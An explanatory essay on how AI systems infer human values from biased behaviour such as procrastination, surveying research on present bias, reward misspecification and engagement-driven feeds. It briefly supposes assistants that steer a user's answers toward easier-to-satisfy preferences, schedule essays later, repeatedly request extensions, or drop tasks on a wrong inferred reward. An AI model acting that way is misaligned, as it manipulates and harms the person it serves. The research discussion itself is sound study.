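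But the student who sensibly waits for an easy day would also refuse the free deadline. And the unaware procrastinator might refuse it more than half the time, since even a slight worry about falling ill on day 1 would put her off. In Bisin and Hyndman's follow-up session, 25% of students declined free email reminders, even though the reminders committed them to nothing. The learner could infer more from a student accepting the free deadline, because one who liked finishing late wouldn't accept it.

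### The case for the long-run self

Even if the learner infers that the student is present-biased, that doesn't settle whether it should help her write on day 1, as she wanted the evening before, or leave her alone, as she wants that morning.

O'Donoghue and Rabin judge how well things go for a person by the preferences of her *long-run self*. They set β to 1, which is how she would see her choices from a time when none of the costs was immediate. They do this because economists use present bias mainly to describe self-control problems, in which people keep choosing immediate relief. The day she gives special weight to also keeps changing, since on day 1 she wants to protect day 1, but by day 2 she no longer cares about that and wants to protect day 2. Ainslie's definition of procrastination fits this view, since he describes it as a choice that a person would reject if she made it some time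 in advance or looked back on it afterwards.

One objection to trusting the long-run self is that it doesn't have to do the work. It's easy for the student to be strict about the essay the evening before she has to work on it, or once the work is over, so we need a reason to trust her only at those times and not when she is facing the essay.

Under a more cautious standard, one outcome would be better only if she prefers it from every point of view. The table shows how the effort of writing on three of the days feels to her at different times, assuming that effort already spent no longer counts.

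| When she considers it | Writing on day 1 | Writing on day 2 | Writing on day 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The evening before | 1.5 | 2.5 | 6.5 |
| Day 1 | 3 | 2.5 | 6.5 |
| Day 2 | 0 | 5 | 6.5 |
| Day 3 | 0 | 0 | 6.5 |
| Day 4 | 0 | 0 | 13 |

Writing on day 4 is worse than writing on day 1 in every row. Even on the morning of day 1, when the unaware student decided to wait, she preferred writing the essay immediately to writing it on day 4. She waited because she expected to write it on day 2. Her decision was therefore a mistake by both her preferences at the time and her long-run preferences.

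The two selves disagree only about whether to write on day 1 or day 2. The aware student delays by just that one day, which leaves her 2 units worse off. The cautious standard can't settle the disagreement, and O'Donoghue and Rabin reject that standard because it too often fails to rank outcomes. It would leave two outcomes unranked even if she preferred one of them on every day but one. If we side with her long-run self, our reason has to be that we think the value of writing the essay a day earlier shouldn't depend on which day she is asked.

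Siding with the long-run self also doesn't mean holding the student to every plan. Ainslie points out that nobody can avoid putting off most of what they could do today. He gives the example of somebody who forgot that their son's piano recital was today. They would break their plan to go to it, and still think afterwards that they were right to. If the student skipped day 1 for something like this, her long-run self wouldn't object.

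### Letting the person decide what counts as a bias

Stuart Armstrong, one of the two researchers who proved that any behaviour fits any reward function, has suggested leaving the decision to the person. In his proposal, something is a bias only if she endorses calling it one, at some level. The learner starts with the preferences her behaviour reveals and subtracts whatever she regards as a bias:

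R = R_r − B,

where R_r is the reward function inferred from her behaviour and B is the correction.

The naive learner inferred from the unaware student's late essays that she gets a bonus of at least 10 units for finishing on day 4. If she says she puts essays off against her better judgement, the learner subtracts the bonus and concludes that she would rather write on day 1. If she says she likes finishing close to the deadline and wouldn't change it, B is zero and the bonus stays. Two students with identical records can therefore get different help, and neither has to accept an economist's view of whether her delay is a mistake.

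This would probably lead a learner to treat most procrastination as a bias. Steel's 2007 review cites a finding that over 95% of procrastinators wish to procrastinate less. But people may say so because they feel they ought to. A student who has always heard that leaving things late is lazy might condemn a habit that suits her well.

Armstrong's answer is to let higher-level preferences overrule lower ones. Suppose someone wants her choices not to depend on options she doesn't take. At dinner, she takes the second-largest slice of cake to avoid looking greedy, and if the largest slice weren't there, she would take a smaller one. This breaks her rule, but on reflection she would probably keep her manners and make an exception. Similarly, the student might want to stop procrastinating, but not if stopping made her work less imaginative. She might also decide that she doesn't want to make her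 choices out of guilt.

The method still depends on how the learner asks her what she endorses. She will probably say yes if it asks, "Do you want to stop wasting time?", but she may say no if it asks whether she wants to give up her free evenings. An AI system that chose the questions could steer her towards whichever answer was easier to satisfy. Armstrong suggests working out what she wanted over a past period, such as the previous year, because the system can no longer influence how she behaved then. But he also wants to count what she would have endorsed during that year if somebody had asked, and that would still depend on how the question was worded.

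The learner may also be unable to work out from her endorsement how much to subtract. If it had inferred a bonus of 50 units and subtracted only 10, it would still make her wait until day 4. She would have to say both that she has a bias and which day she would choose without it.

### Is there a rational person underneath?

Subtracting biases from people's choices makes sense only if coherent preferences remain. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that economists have no good reason to expect this. They criticise economists for treating departures from rational choice as mistakes and then trying to reconstruct what people would have chosen if they had reasoned correctly. In their view, economists who do this picture a human being as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. Peysakhovich's model of the dieter is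 a clear example of this approach, since it treats the rewards of her deliberate system as her true rewards.

The aware student shows why this is a serious objection. She knows how much effort each day would take and correctly predicts what she will do on all of them. Her reasoning has no faults to remove, yet on day 1 she still finds today's 3 units worse than tomorrow's 5. She can't work out how much today should matter just by reasoning correctly. An economist who calls her wait a mistake is adding a standard of his own, and a learner that "corrects" it isn't uncovering a preference she already had.

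The objection is much weaker in the case of the unaware student. She made an error of fact when she believed that she would write on day 2, and correcting it doesn't require an inner rational agent. If an assistant truthfully told her on day 1 that she would otherwise write on day 4, and she believed it, she would still be as present-biased as before, but she would write the essay at once because 3 is less than 6.5.

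Someone who rejects the inner rational agent can also take people's complaints about themselves seriously. The students who set deadlines in Bisin and Hyndman's experiment wanted to bind themselves, and nobody had to work out what an idealised version of them would choose. Sugden has argued elsewhere that economists should care about giving people opportunities instead of satisfying the preferences they ought to have. An assistant could follow this advice by offering the student a deadline and letting her decide whether to accept it. This would suit the aware student well but do little for the unaware one, who has more to lose yet sees no point in accepting.

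### Standards for an assistant

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that researchers rely too heavily on preferences, because preferences don't capture what people mean by values such as kindness, and some values can't be compared on a single scale. An evening with an old friend and an essay finished in good time may both matter to the student, without any number for how much more one matters than the other. A learner that fits a reward function to her choices will always produce such a number, whether or not it means anything.

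They propose that AI systems should follow standards suited to their social role, and that the people affected should agree on those standards. We already judge human helpers this way. A good tutor reminds a student about her essay and tells her that she tends to underestimate how long she will put it off, but he doesn't lock her phone unless she has asked him to. He can do this without deciding whether her plans or her delays show what she really wants.

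However, people may not agree on the standards. A university might want an assistant that gets students to submit essays early, the developer might want one that students enjoy using, and students might not all want the same thing. Even a clear role leaves room for what a particular student wants. One student asks her tutor to chase her every day, while another works better when left alone, and a good tutor tries to find out which approach suits each student. But a shared standard could still guide the assistant while it is unsure what a student wants. For example, it could remind her once, explain why, and stop if she asks.

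## How much harm does a wrong model of the person do?

An assistant that wrongly concludes that a student likes finishing late could do her a lot of harm or hardly any. If it copies her habits, she ends up about where she would have been without it, but if it tries to give her more of what it thinks she wants, it can make her finish later than she ever has.

### Copying a delay and maximising it

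In *LLM-driven Imitation of Subrational Behavior*, Coletta, Dwarakanath and colleagues (2024) trained a program to imitate students in O'Donoghue and Rabin's example, who must choose which film to miss in order to write a report due in four days. They had no records of real students, so they asked GPT-4 to impersonate students with grade averages of 1, 3 and 4.5 and say on which day each would write the report. They collected ten answers per grade average and trained the program to choose each day about as often as GPT-4 had.

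The lower the grade average, the later the program wrote the report. A second program, which learned from a hand-written reward, always wrote it on day 1. In that reward, missing the film subtracted 1, 2, 4 or 7 units depending on the day, and the report added 14. The link with grades is weak evidence about real students, because the prompt told GPT-4 that grades measure commitment to academic work. But the experiment is a fair illustration of imitation, which reproduced the delay in its data without adding to it.

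An assistant that optimises for a wrongly inferred preference can make a person's procrastination worse. Suppose a student writes 10% of her essays on day 1, 20% on day 2, 30% on day 3 and 40% on day 4, and an essay takes 3, 5, 8 or 13 units of effort on those days respectively. She spends an average of 8.9 units per essay, and so would a program that imitated her. A learner that assumes she is Boltzmann-rational infers that she prefers day 4, since she picks it most often, and treats her choices of other days as mistakes. An assistant that maximises this inferred reward schedules every essay for day 4, which raises her average effort to 13 units.

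The gap between imitating the student and optimising for her inferred preferences widens when the assistant has options that she never used. Suppose the learner has summed up her preferences as "the later the better", and the assistant can email her tutor to ask for an extension. An imitator wouldn't do this, because it has no record of her doing it. An optimiser would ask for an extension every time, and then for another, whereas the student herself stops putting the essay off when the deadline arrives.

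Imitation is safer here only because it leaves her as she is. It would never save her any of those 8.9 units.

### The paper that Alice seemed not to want

The learner in the essay example could attach a separate bonus to each day, so it explained the delay as a preference for being late. In a 2017 blog post, later republished on the AI Alignment Forum, Steinhardt and Evans gave their learner less freedom, and it made a different mistake. Alice has nine days to write a paper. Working on it lowers her utility by 1 unit, and the learner has to infer how much she values having it done. That value falls very slightly with each day of delay, so a rational Alice would write the paper on day 1 or never.

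Alice waited until the last possible day to write the paper. After six days, a learner that allowed only for random slips was very confident that the paper wasn't worth the work to her. When she wrote it, the learner attributed her whole record to a high rate of slips, and its estimate of how much she cared returned to roughly where it had started. A second learner, which also allowed for hyperbolic discounting, never became confident that she didn't care.

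The first learner's mistake is most dangerous midway through. On day 6, an assistant that relied on it might drop the paper from her calendar or accept an invitation for day 9. If that kept her from writing, the learner would not get the evidence that would correct its mistake.

### Ninety-nine boring days

A model can predict someone's behaviour more accurately than another and still be worse at identifying what they value. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model that assumes she enjoys boring tasks predicts her behaviour correctly on 99 days out of 100. A model that has her goal exactly right is correct every day, but one that has it only roughly right might be wrong on two or three. Choosing between the two imperfect models by accuracy would therefore favour the one that misses her goal entirely.

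The error becomes obvious when circumstances change. If a shortcut to the goal appears, the system predicts that she will ignore it and continue the boring task. An assistant that maximised the inferred reward would look for more boring tasks.

One objection is that a student's behaviour would show in its details that she is revising for an exam. She goes back to the topics she got wrong, which someone reading her notes for fun has no reason to do, so a system that took the exam into account could make finer predictions. Steinhardt and Evans consider this reasonable, but they point out that people once expected programs to predict the next word in a text better if they modelled the tree structure that linguists think sentences have. Programs that treated sentences as plain sequences predicted words better than programs that modelled the trees.

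Forgetfulness causes similar trouble. If someone keeps forgetting her passwords, a learner might infer that she likes resetting them.

### When a mistake is good evidence

A learner with the right model of someone's errors can sometimes infer more from her than from a rational person. Suppose the student can also hand in nothing, and let M be the value of her mark. A time-consistent student writes on day 1, with 3 units of effort, so all a learner can conclude is that M is more than 3. The unaware procrastinator, with β at one half, writes on day 4. The mark arrives later, so she counts it at half its value, and she writes only if

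M/2 > 13.

A learner given her β can therefore infer from her lateness that her mark is worth more than 26 units to her.

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) tested this idea with simulated people. Real people would have been hard to use because nobody knows their exact reward functions. The researchers generated 20 small random worlds, each with ten states and 64 possible reward functions, and simulated eight kinds of irrationality, including random errors, short-sightedness, hyperbolic discounting, optimism and an illusion of control over chance events. They gave the learner up to 30 steps of each person's behavior and an exact model of that person's irrationality.

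With 30 steps, seven of the eight kinds of irrationality led to better inferences than perfect rationality did. The exception was a distorted view of gains and losses. However, Chan and colleagues compared each irrationality at the strength that worked best, and many other strengths made inference harder. Real people's biases won't necessarily be at the most informative strength.

They also simulated a driver merging into traffic who had one of four possible reward functions. When she planned seven steps ahead, she merged in much the same way whichever one she had, and the learner typically gave her true reward function a probability of 25%, no better than a guess. When she planned only three steps ahead, a strong liking for speed made her leave the road to overtake the car in front. The probability then rose to about 50%.

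When Chan and colleagues had the learner assume that a biased person was Boltzmann-rational, it could end up with a worse estimate of the person's values than it started with. In one example, a short-sighted person takes a small reward nearby because she can't see a larger one further off, and the learner infers that the distant reward can't be much better.

But the model didn't have to be exact. A model with the right kind of bias but the wrong strength often still led to much better inferences than assuming Boltzmann rationality. Inferences improved even when the model confused two forms of short-sightedness, planning only a fixed number of steps ahead and discounting the future too steeply.

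### Which errors a learner can survive

These simulations cover particular biases, so they can't rule out that some other small error would be disastrous. No model of a person will be perfect, except perhaps in very narrow domains, so Skalse and Abate consider it crucial to know whether a mostly accurate model leads to a mostly accurate reward function.

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) assumes that the learner has unlimited data, and counts an error in the model of the person as harmless if the inferred reward function has the same best policies as the true one. By this standard, a learner that assumes perfect choice can't tolerate any error. One that assumes Boltzmann rationality can tolerate a great many, as long as the person's best action in every situation is also her most likely one. Her mistakes don't have to follow the Boltzmann formula.

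Suppose a student should always start early, and her only options are to start or to wait. The learner eventually infers that she prefers starting early if she does so 51% of the time, but that she prefers waiting if she starts early only 49% of the time. The unaware procrastinator never starts on day 1, so her errors are far too frequent for the learner to infer her preference correctly.

The learner can also be completely wrong about α, the parameter for how reliably the person picks the better option, and still rank every policy in the right order. But the ranking is not guaranteed to be right if the learner is wrong about how she discounts the future or how the world responds to her actions. In 2022, Skalse and Abate assumed that a nearly correct discount factor would give a nearly correct ranking of policies.

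In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved that an error in the assumed discount factor, however small, can make the inferred reward function about as far from the true one as an unrelated one would be. The same is true of small errors about how the world works. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that the functions rank all policies in the same order and 1 means that they rank them in opposite orders. Unrelated reward functions are about 0.5 apart.

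A small error in the model of a person can cause a large error in the values inferred from her choices when a large gain and a large loss almost cancel out. Suppose a woman borrows £100,000 and agrees to repay £101,000 next month. She gives next month's money a weight of 0.989, so the repayment feels like £99,889 and the loan looks worth taking. A learner that sets the weight at 0.991 calculates that the repayment feels like £100,091. To explain why she borrowed, it must infer that she likes being in debt, and that this is worth at least £91 to her. If she borrowed a hundred times as much on the same terms, that figure would rise to £9,100, with the same error in the weight.

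They also prove that if a person's behaviour departs even slightly from what a Boltzmann model predicts, the inferred reward function can be almost the opposite of the true one. For example, a library reader might choose the quiet room 50.1% of the time. If a tiny disturbance lowers that to 49.9%, the learner infers the opposite preference. The distance measure ignores how strongly she feels, so it treats this as a complete reversal. If she barely cares which room she sits in, the mistake does her very little harm, but if she cares a lot and her choices are very unreliable, it could matter.

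### A more hopeful theorem

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) starts with a similarly gloomy result. When a person can choose from a continuous range of actions, such as steering angles, a model of her that is almost exactly right can still lead the learner to infer a very wrong reward. But the proof needs a strange person, whose behaviour departs from the model only at the exact actions the learner happened to record. In the paper's example, an action in a tiny interval around the recorded one is a billion times more likely than the model predicts, while everything outside the interval stays the same.

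For less contrived people, they prove that the error in the reward shrinks as the model improves. If θ is the true list of reward parameters and θ′ is the inferred one, then

average of ‖θ′ − θ‖² ≤ (2/c) × D.

D measures how far the model's predictions are from the person's behaviour, averaged over the situations she meets. The constant c measures how sharply the fit gets worse as the assumed reward moves away from the best-fitting one.

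The theorem assumes, roughly, that if raising the reward for something has made a choice less popular, raising it further won't make that choice popular again. For example, making chocolate ice cream nicer shouldn't turn a chocolate lover towards vanilla. Hong and colleagues think this assumption is natural for many people but give a simple navigation problem in which it fails. They warn that anyone who relies on the theorem when the assumption fails could get a catastrophically bad reward without knowing it.

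They also show that D is at most proportional to the learner's error about the discount factor, which seems to contradict Skalse and Abate. But this upper limit can be very loose. With two actions, rewards of at most 1 unit and discount factors of 0.99 and 0.989, it is about 36. A model that assigned a 1% chance to something a person did half the time would have a D of only about 1.6.

Hong and colleagues' experiments were more encouraging than this limit suggests. In three small grids and a video game called Lunar Lander, small errors in the model of a simulated person led to small errors in the inferred reward. They also collected games of Lunar Lander from ten real people, who tended to underestimate gravity and crash before they reached the landing pad. The learner had to infer the pad's location from these flights. Its estimate steadily improved as the researchers moved its model from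 near-perfect play towards the way these people played.

This is rare evidence from real people, but it's a narrow test. The learner had to infer only one number, the researchers knew the right answer, and the participants unambiguously wanted to avoid crashing.

### Why the findings differ

Much of the disagreement comes from how wide a range of reward functions the learner can consider. Hong and colleagues' learner had to find one number, and Chan and colleagues' had at most 64 candidates in the random worlds. Skalse and Abate allow almost any reward function, including ones with huge gains and losses that cancel out. They acknowledge that their analysis is worst-case, and that ruling out some reward functions in advance could avoid some of the bad cases, as long as the true one remains.

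They also object to how Hong and colleagues measure error. Two reward functions can have very similar numbers but rank policies in opposite orders, for example when all the numbers are close to zero. Hong and colleagues also assume that only one reward function fits the data best, which is usually false.

The essay falls between the two. Suppose the unaware student's true β is one half, and the learner correctly models her as unaware but assumes a different β. The learner attributes any delay that its assumed β doesn't explain to a bonus for finishing on later days, which arrives with her mark. The table shows the smallest bonus for day 4, compared with day 1, that would account for what she did.

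| β the learner assumes | Smallest bonus for finishing on day 4 |
|---|---|
| 1 (no present bias) | 10 |
| 0.9 | 8.2 |
| 0.8 | 6 |
| 0.7 | 3.1 |
| 0.5 (correct) | 0 |

Here the error in the reward shrinks steadily as the model improves, much as Hong and colleagues would hope. Writing on day 4 takes 10 more units of effort than writing on day 1, so even a learner that assumes a β of 0.9 would schedule the essay for day 1 if it settled on the smallest bonus that explains the delay. But a larger bonus would explain the delay equally well, so the learner also needs a reason to prefer small ones. Without one, almost any reward could fit the behaviour, which is the problem Skalse and Abate describe.

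Leaving out present bias is therefore a much more serious mistake than misjudging its strength. To limit the damage from remaining errors, Skalse and Abate recommend inspecting the inferred reward before using it, combining behaviour with other evidence, and using planning methods that allow for the reward being wrong. A planner using such methods might not request a fourth extension even if its reward function ranked that option highest.

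### Feeds that learn from clicks

Recommendation feeds already work a bit like the optimiser in the essay example. They learn from what people click on and how long they stay, then look for whatever will increase both. The data is plentiful and well organised, since a company can store both what was on the screen and what the user did. But Steinhardt and Evans point out that it has systematic gaps. It covers many of the routine days people spend working towards a goal, but few of the days when they reach it. A company may know that someone reads Wikipedia most evenings for a course, but not that she passed the exam and got an internship because of it.

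*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), by the economist Sendhil Mullainathan and the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, models a user who, like Peysakhovich's dieter, has an impulsive system and a deliberate one. The deliberate system would stop scrolling once the feed was no longer worth her time, but the impulsive one keeps going as long as the next item is tempting. The platform sees only how much she consumes, so even if its designers want to make her happy, they may give her a feed she would rather not have.

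For example, suppose she spends ten minutes a day on an app and, on reflection, values that time at 5 units. The platform then switches to more tempting videos, and she stays for an hour. If each of the extra 50 minutes leaves her 0.1 units worse off than she would otherwise have been, the whole hour is worth nothing to her. The platform measures time spent, so it counts the change as a sixfold improvement.

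In this model, longer use can be a sign that she is better off, because she may stay longer when the videos become more useful. But an extra hour of use looks the same in the data whether or not she benefits, so the platform needs other evidence to tell the two cases apart.

One option is to ask users what they want. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025), Smitha Milli and colleagues compared posts chosen by Twitter's ranking in early 2023 with the posts the same people would have seen in chronological order. The ranking showed them more angry political posts and more hostility towards the other side. Users did not prefer the political posts it chose, and said these posts made them feel worse about their political opponents. The team also tried ranking posts by what users said they wanted. This reduced the anger and hostility,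 but it may have had the side effect of showing people more of their own side's views, which they hadn't necessarily asked for.

### What language models already know about procrastination

A language model is less likely to infer that a student enjoys last-minute panic, because its training data includes a lot of writing about procrastination, much of it regretful. It can therefore start with procrastination as an explanation, which a naive learner cannot.

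GPT-4's impersonations are some evidence of this knowledge, since it predicted that some students would put off a report though the prompt didn't mention procrastination. Coletta and colleagues also told it that it had lost a $5 bet and could play double or nothing at even odds. It accepted ten times out of ten, but only three times out of ten when they told it that it had won the first bet. Psychologists have found the same pattern in people, who tend to take risks to recover a loss but avoid them when they are ahead.

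GPT-4 was less reliable about human weakness in a version of the marshmallow experiment, in which a child can have one treat now or two later. With the original 15-minute wait, it was more likely to have the child wait. The researchers used a two-hour wait instead, and GPT-4 then had a two-year-old take one treat immediately and a five-year-old hold out for two. A model can correctly predict that children are impatient but be wrong about how impatient they are. GPT-4 is an old model, so newer ones may do better.

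Knowing how people lapse is also different from knowing what they want. Steinhardt and Evans describe Bob, a smoker who would keep smoking even if an effective treatment were available. The theory that he values smoking therefore predicts his behaviour even in situations he has never faced. People reject that theory because of what they know about addiction, and in 2017 Steinhardt and Evans thought this kind of knowledge would be hard to write down as formal assumptions. A language model may have learned some of it from text without anyone formalising it. But the model could use that knowledge to imitate Bob or to help him, depending on its training and instructions.

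General knowledge can also lead to the opposite mistake. Suppose 19 out of 20 students who always finish late are procrastinating, and one works best that way. With the numbers from the earlier reminder example, asking first is worthwhile only if the assistant is less than 90% sure that a student is procrastinating. An assistant that knew these odds would be 95% sure, so it would remind everyone without asking, and the student who works best by finishing late would get an unwanted reminder with every essay. She can at least tell it to stop, and a language model should understand her.

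Testing whether a model infers wishes correctly is harder than testing whether it predicts behaviour. Researchers could show the model a student's calendar and stated goals and ask what she wants when the two conflict, but they would need a correct answer to compare with its reply. Chan and colleagues avoided this problem by simulating people, since real people's reports of their preferences might be distorted by the same biases the researchers were studying. Some writers have suggested using the choices people make after long reflection, but researchers would still have to decide when to ask the student, since her answer can change overnight.
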